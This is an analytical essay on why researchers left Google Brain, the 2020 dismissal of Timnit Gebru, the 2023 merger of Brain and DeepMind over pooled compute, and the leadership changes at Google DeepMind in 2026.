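Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, had moved to Google by then and wanted LaMDA released too. In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, he recalled that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who expected the model to make things up and damage the search business, while the other half thought it was the future of search. "We were desperate to try and ship it," he said. He left and co-founded a chatbot company, Inflection AI, some months before ChatGPT came out. Suleyman now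 runs AI at Microsoft, so he has some interest in describing Google as timid, but his account matches the *Journal*'s. Executives with authority over Google's products had made the decision. Since even a DeepMind founder could not get LaMDA released, the obstacle was probably not a quarrel between the laboratories.

### Shazeer's return and second exit

Character.AI could launch what it liked, but by 2024 it was struggling. Kruppa and Thomas reported in *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius* (2024) that Google licensed the company's technology on the condition that Shazeer return. The licence was the official reason for the payment, but according to Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius* (2024), which quotes the opening of the same article, people inside Google widely saw his return as the main reason.

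The $2.7 billion covered the licence and part of Shazeer's team as well as Shazeer himself. His own share was hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had helped to bring him back, said around that time that the company had been too timid about releasing AI, which was more or less what Shazeer had complained about in 2021.

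Shazeer stayed at Google for less than two years after it made him a co-leader of Gemini. *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026) reported his announcement on 17 June 2026 and described him as a key figure in helping Gemini catch up with ChatGPT. In the statement quoted in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026), he praised his colleagues, called leaving "a difficult decision" and made no complaint about Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began.

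When Shazeer left Google for the second time, in 2026, the company was already selling chatbots, and Brain and DeepMind had been a single laboratory for three years, so neither a blocked product nor a divided organisation is likely to explain his exit. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* offers some general explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and their shares could make new employees richer than those of an already listed company. Researchers also consider how much computing power they will get, which company is likely to lead the field and whether they trust its managers. Shazeer has not said which of these mattered to him.

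### The dismissal of Timnit Gebru

While Shazeer and De Freitas thought Google was too cautious about language models, other researchers left because they thought it was suppressing criticism of the models. The dispute began with a paper that Timnit Gebru refused to withdraw in 2020. Emily Bender, a University of Washington professor who co-wrote it, gave a draft to a journalist, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes its contents.

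Gebru, Bender and their colleagues warned that large models use a lot of energy and mostly benefit rich organisations. They also argued that the internet text used in training is too vast for anyone to check properly for racist and sexist material. They were concerned that work on ever larger models takes effort away from systems that might understand language or learn from smaller, carefully chosen data. Finally, they warned that people can easily mistake fluent text for the product of understanding, which makes the models useful for deception.

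Jeff Dean told staff that Gebru's paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had given Google only a day to review it. The draft had 128 references and discussed some of that work, although its authors thought the improvements were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". His experience suggests that Google applied an unusual standard to Gebru's paper, but this is only one researcher's account.

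Gebru told Google that she would leave unless it met certain conditions. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. She said she had asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she returned. More than 2,600 employees signed a letter supporting her. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead on the Ethical AI team, accusing her of transferring files out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and about Gebru's dismissal.

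Samy Bengio, who managed both women and had been among Brain's first employees, resigned that April after about 14 years at Google. His farewell email mentioned "other exciting opportunities" and not the firings, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the firings had influenced him (*Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*). Two other employees openly linked their resignations to Gebru's treatment. David Baker, a director who worked on user safety, wrote that her exit had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler", and the software engineer Vinesh Kannan said that Google had mistreated Gebru and a recruiter, April Christina Curley. Reuters' *Two Google engineers resign over firing of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru* does not identify either of them as a Brain employee, so it is unclear whether the laboratory lost them.

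### Adept and OpenAI

David Luan started Adept in January 2022 with co-founders including Vaswani and Parmar. The company built AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer for a user. Luan is the best-known critic of the Brain Credit Marketplace, but he told Latent Space that "a big part of why I started Adept" was that he expected the next advances to come from developing models and products together, using customer feedback.

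OpenAI found it harder to recruit in its early days. Luan recalled having to pitch it as more than a smaller Google Brain for people who did not want to commute to Mountain View or live in London. By 2022 it could attract Google's staff more easily. The Information reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had hired at least five Google AI employees in the months before ChatGPT's release, and that they had helped prepare the chatbot. At least four more researchers had since moved from Brain.

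Business Insider named the first five as Barret Zoph, Liam Fedus, Luke Metz, Jacob Menick and Rapha Gontijo Lopes, but did not say which laboratory each had left, so some may have come from DeepMind. ForkLog's *OpenAI hired former Google employees to build ChatGPT* reports, based on LinkedIn profiles, that at least six people from the two laboratories combined moved to OpenAI from September 2022 onward.

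Two former Brain employees told The Information that some of their colleagues found the culture lethargic, with too much red tape and caution about new products. Jacob Devlin, who had led the development of BERT, a language model used in Google's search engine, was among those who left for OpenAI, but he returned to Google within months, Victor and Efrati reported in *AI Boomerang*. Google's new limits on publication later drove out "another round of researchers", according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*.

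### How many left because of DeepMind?

None of these people publicly gave the rivalry with DeepMind as a reason for leaving. Their most common complaint was that Google would not release products or was slow to release them. Gebru's supporters objected to how the company treated her, and the researchers who left over publishing objected to a rule that Dean had made for his own division. Hardly anyone mentioned money, but people seldom volunteer it as a motive, and most of the researchers who introduced the Transformer went on to found companies in which they held shares.

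Computing power is the complaint easiest to connect to DeepMind, because both laboratories used chips from the same owner, and Brain's researchers might have had more if DeepMind had taken fewer. But Luan criticized how Brain divided its own share, and he did not say that he left because of it.

The departing researchers' silence about DeepMind does not prove that the rivalry played no part in their decisions. Employees often avoid criticising former colleagues in public, and in 2023 reporters mainly wanted to know how Google had fallen behind OpenAI. The rivalry may also have made Google a more frustrating place to work without being anyone's main reason to leave. However, showing that it contributed would require direct testimony, and the researchers' own accounts point to Google's managers.

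DeepMind also lost researchers, including the former employees who spoke to Smith in 2023 and, after the merger, Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin. In June 2026, two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Competitors could therefore recruit from both laboratories, including DeepMind, which had stronger central direction.

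Famous cases are also weak evidence of how often Brain's researchers left. Investors and competitors were unusually eager to hire the Transformer's eight authors, who therefore had far better offers than a typical colleague. *Several former Google and Meta employees have joined OpenAI* (Ghura, 2023) reported that OpenAI employed 59 former Google staff in February 2023. That figure covers all of Google, regardless of when people left, while Dean alone oversaw thousands of researchers in 2021. Comparing the two laboratories would require each one's headcount and departures by year.

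## How duplication and departures became the case for a merger

Some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, advised Sundar Pichai to combine Brain and DeepMind. Jeff Dean argued for a joint project in a one-page memo. He told Latent Space he had written that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources" and had proposed a single model to replace the separate language and image efforts. Google's leaders took the plan to the board.

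People described these early steps after the merger, when it was easy to claim foresight. Dean gave no date for his memo, but he named DeepMind's Chinchilla and Flamingo among the competing efforts, so he probably wrote it in 2022 or early 2023. If Manyika's advice came before ChatGPT, Pichai already had the idea of a merger when OpenAI's success gave him a reason to hurry.

Dean also named the joint model Gemini, Latin for "twins", because two similar organisations were coming together. He liked the reference to NASA's Gemini programme too, which had prepared for the Apollo flights to the Moon.

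Victor and Efrati made the Gemini project public in March 2023 with their report for The Information, *Alphabet’s Google and DeepMind Pause Grudges, Join Forces to Chase OpenAI*. Work had begun only weeks earlier, after Google's chatbot Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's summary of their report, *"Gemini": Google and Deepmind develop GPT-4 competition*. The model would reportedly have a trillion parameters and train on tens of thousands of TPUs. Analytics India Magazine named Dean as the project's leader.

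Ynetnews' *AI wars*, also drawing on The Information, attributed the truce to the enormous computing power needed to build a competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4. It traced the earlier hostility mostly to disagreements over ethical oversight, which fits DeepMind's failed attempt to win a more independent legal structure. So the press was citing compute as the reason for cooperation about three weeks before Google announced a merger.

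### The announcement of 20 April 2023

Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that Brain would leave Google Research and join DeepMind in a new unit, with Hassabis as chief executive. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and advising both the new unit and Google Research. His first task was to lead work on a series of powerful models that could handle several kinds of data. Manyika took over the rest of Google Research, including its work on algorithms, quantum computing, health and responsible AI.

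Pichai called Dean's new role "elevated". Two anonymous people told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both accounts could be true, since a more senior title can come with fewer staff.

The new structure favored DeepMind's managers. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-serving DeepMind researcher, ran the unit's research and led a new scientific board, and Zoubin Ghahramani, from Google's side, reported to him. Eli Collins joined Hassabis's leadership team to run products. DeepMind also gave up some of its separateness, a process Alphabet had begun earlier. In February 2023 Alphabet had said it would move DeepMind out of Other Bets and count it among its corporate costs, because DeepMind's technology was going into Alphabet's other businesses.

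### Who gave which reason

Pichai wrote that one team "backed by the computational resources of Google" would significantly accelerate progress. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that they needed greater speed, better collaboration and simpler decisions. Both men also said the merger would help Google develop AI safely. They made these statements publicly on the day of the announcement, while Dean's memo and Hassabis's fullest explanation of the compute problem became public later.

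| Reason | By April 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Pichai and Hassabis, on the record; press reports on Gemini | Dean and Hassabis, on the record |
| People | Pichai and Hassabis, on the record, as talent to combine | Dean, on the record, as talent that Google had divided |
| Speed | Pichai and Hassabis, on the record | Pichai, on the record, in April 2024 |
| Safety | Pichai and Hassabis, on the record | Pichai, on the record, in April 2024 |
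| Researchers leaving | The press, by association | The press, by association |

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned departures in the announcements. They wrote about the talent they were combining. Dean's complaint about "our best people" concerned staff who were still at Google but working on separate projects. Hassabis also didn't mention departures in his February 2026 explanation, where he said that Google had better talent than anywhere else.

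Journalists, rather than Google, linked the departures to the case for a merger. Analytics India Magazine called for the laboratories to align, then reported that Jacob Devlin had left for OpenAI. After the merger, Sifted described the pooling of resources alongside AI researchers' growing choice of employers. Executives may well have worried about losing people, and a faster laboratory with more chips might have kept some of them. Google's silence is weak evidence about whether departures motivated the merger, because a company trying to keep its staff would be unlikely to announce that they were leaving.

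The two men explained safety less than their other reasons for the merger. A single laboratory can apply one set of tests and has no internal competitor to beat, but neither man made that argument. The 2023 reorganisation also left responsible AI with Google Research, while the most capable models went to Google DeepMind. A year later, Pichai moved Google Research's responsible-AI teams closer to the teams building the models.

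### How much was pooled compute worth?

Hassabis made the strongest version of the compute argument in February 2026, when he said in an interview that Google "didn't have enough compute to have two, you know, frontier projects" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). He was speaking almost three years after the merger and just after a successful model release, but the reports of March 2023 show that he hadn't invented the reason in hindsight.

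If each laboratory had 10,000 chips and could spare them all for three months, pooling them would double the largest possible training run. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At fourfold growth, computing power doubles every six months, so pooling would save half a year.

| Split before pooling | Increase in the larger laboratory's biggest run | Time saved at fourfold growth | Time saved at fivefold growth |
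|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 2 times | 6.0 months | 5.2 months |
| Two thirds and one third | 1.5 times | 3.5 months | 3.0 months |
| PaLM's compute, plus Gopher's and Chinchilla's | 1.43 times | 3.1 months | 2.7 months |

The last row uses the training runs that Google and DeepMind completed around the turn of 2022. By that measure, pooling would have moved Google about three months ahead of where it was. The gain comes only once, so if the combined budget then grows as fast as everyone else's, Google keeps those months but doesn't pull further ahead.

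Half a year is still a long time in this industry, and the calculation leaves out some savings. A large model needs many smaller experiments before the final run, and two teams building similar models will duplicate some of those experiments and some of the engineering work. But a single project loses the benefit of independent work, which had given Google the Chinchilla result.

Hassabis's argument leaves unclear why pooling chips required a merger. Alphabet owned all the chips and could have given most of them to one project while keeping the laboratories separate, as it had begun to do with Gemini. A merger does make it easier to stick to such a decision, because one manager can settle disputes that would otherwise go to Pichai. That is a good reason to merge, but it has more to do with authority than with a shortage of chips.

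### What Google gained

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. In April 2024 Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that combining the laboratories had "helped accelerate" them. In the same note he moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind to put compute-intensive work in one place. The merger had evidently not removed all the duplication that Dean complained about.

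The best evidence for the merger in its first three years was Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported immediate praise for its reasoning and coding, after three years in which analysts had said Google was behind. Alphabet's shares had risen about 65% by the end of 2025, which Fortune credited to Gemini 3 and a popular image generator. But share prices are a poor measure of a laboratory, and Fortune also pointed to a chip deal with Anthropic and growth in Google's cloud business, neither of which depended much on who ran AI research.

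Gemini 3's lead was brief. By August 2026, Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because it still trailed competitors in areas such as coding, according to *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people. Observers had expected the model at Google's developer conference in May. Alphabet's shares fell more than 3% when Bloomberg reported the delay in an article that The Next Web summarised in *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*.

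Google recovered again that autumn. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model first on its index, although only selected users could try it. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which Artificial Analysis ranked third. Neon scored about as well as Anthropic's best models as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task, so Google had closed much of the gap that had worried its engineers in the summer.

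Carbon held first place for less than three weeks. When the lead changes that quickly, even the three months in the table's last row could determine which company is ahead. A ranking on any one date is therefore weak evidence of how Google organised its laboratories in 2023.

### Shortages, rules and duplicate tools

Concentrating computing power on Gemini left too little for other work. The Next Web reported that Google engineers who tried to use AI in their own jobs often hit limits caused by internal competition for computing power. Cai's sources also described tension between Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, which rents TPUs to customers. The merger had ended the competition between Brain and DeepMind for chips, but paying customers had become a much larger competitor. Even Gemini ran short. Two of the sources said that limited capacity and disagreements among its many project leaders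 had left too little computing power for coding.

Publishing also became harder. In a July 2026 column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Parmy Olson wrote that Google had recently told its AI scientists to wait six months before publishing, to see whether their research could help Gemini. Dean's earlier rule on holding back papers had not covered DeepMind. Having a single laboratory made it simpler to impose a wait on everyone, though Google might have introduced one without a merger, since every competitor was now reading its papers.

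Duplication also came back elsewhere in Google. The Cloud, Android and DeepMind teams were all building AI coding tools, and Olson counted at least four such products. She blamed a promotion system that rewards managers for launching products and then moving on. If she is right, the overlap between Brain and DeepMind was part of a wider pattern that merging two laboratories could not fix. Kavukcuoglu was trying to unite the coding tools by mid-2026.

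Researchers kept leaving after the merger. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had played key roles in building Gemini, followed John Jumper to Anthropic in 2026. Olson doubted that money explained the most famous exits, because people like Jumper and Shazeer were already very rich. She thought researchers wanted to work where the best models were.

Former employees gave The Next Web's source a similar explanation. But several others said publicly that they had resigned over an April 2026 deal that let the US military use Google's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. The losses show that a merged laboratory with a great deal of compute can still lose its best-known scientists, but not that it lost more of them than two separate laboratories would have.

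### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took charge of the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Dean left after 27 years at Google to start a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) with his longtime colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's other original technical co-lead, also left to help found it.

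Hassabis presented his move as a choice. He wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture" as very capable AI came closer, and he would continue to run Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. Some reporting supports this. A Semafor report cited in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) said he had been passing duties to Kavukcuoglu for a year. Two of Cai's sources said he had handed management of Gemini to deputies soon after starting it in 2023.

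Others saw a loss of power at DeepMind. Olson wrote in The Week's press review *Google* (2026) that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out among the company's leaders. Four of Cai's sources said that some of DeepMind's leaders had lost influence after Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in 2025, a job that took him from London to Mountain View. Google also moved several nontechnical teams out of DeepMind and into its corporate structure. Axios reported that some employees noticed that Hassabis had been a chief executive, while his successor was only a senior vice president.

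The two readings could both be true, since a scientist who never much liked running a business might gladly give up a job whose most important powers had already gone to someone else. The only evidence for a quarrel is suspicion from unnamed people. There is much better evidence that control over Gemini shifted, including Hassabis's remark that the models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while".

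Dean's exit looks friendlier. Google is a founding investor in his company, and a spokesperson told Axios that his departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected. Cade Metz of the *New York Times*, quoted in The Week, thought venture funding and the chance to run his own company had drawn Dean away. Neither of the men who had led the labs before the merger now ran the combined one. Its head had spent 13 years at DeepMind but worked in Brain's old home town, so it is hard to say that either side had won.

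The merger's effect is just as hard to separate from everything else Google changed. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders became willing to release products they had held back, and Sergey Brin returned to work on the models. Google rehired Shazeer in 2024, consolidated its research teams a second time and spent far more on chips. Any of these changes could have improved Gemini. The delays of 2026 also have several possible causes, including bureaucracy and a late start on coding, and Google's competitors were improving at the same time.

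Nobody can know how Alphabet would have done if it had kept two laboratories. The company has not published records of how it divided its chips before and after April 2023, or of how long comparable models took to build, which would help answer this. The first Gemini, the result closest in time to the merger, does not clearly show the merger's effect, because Brain and DeepMind had started the project while they were still separate.
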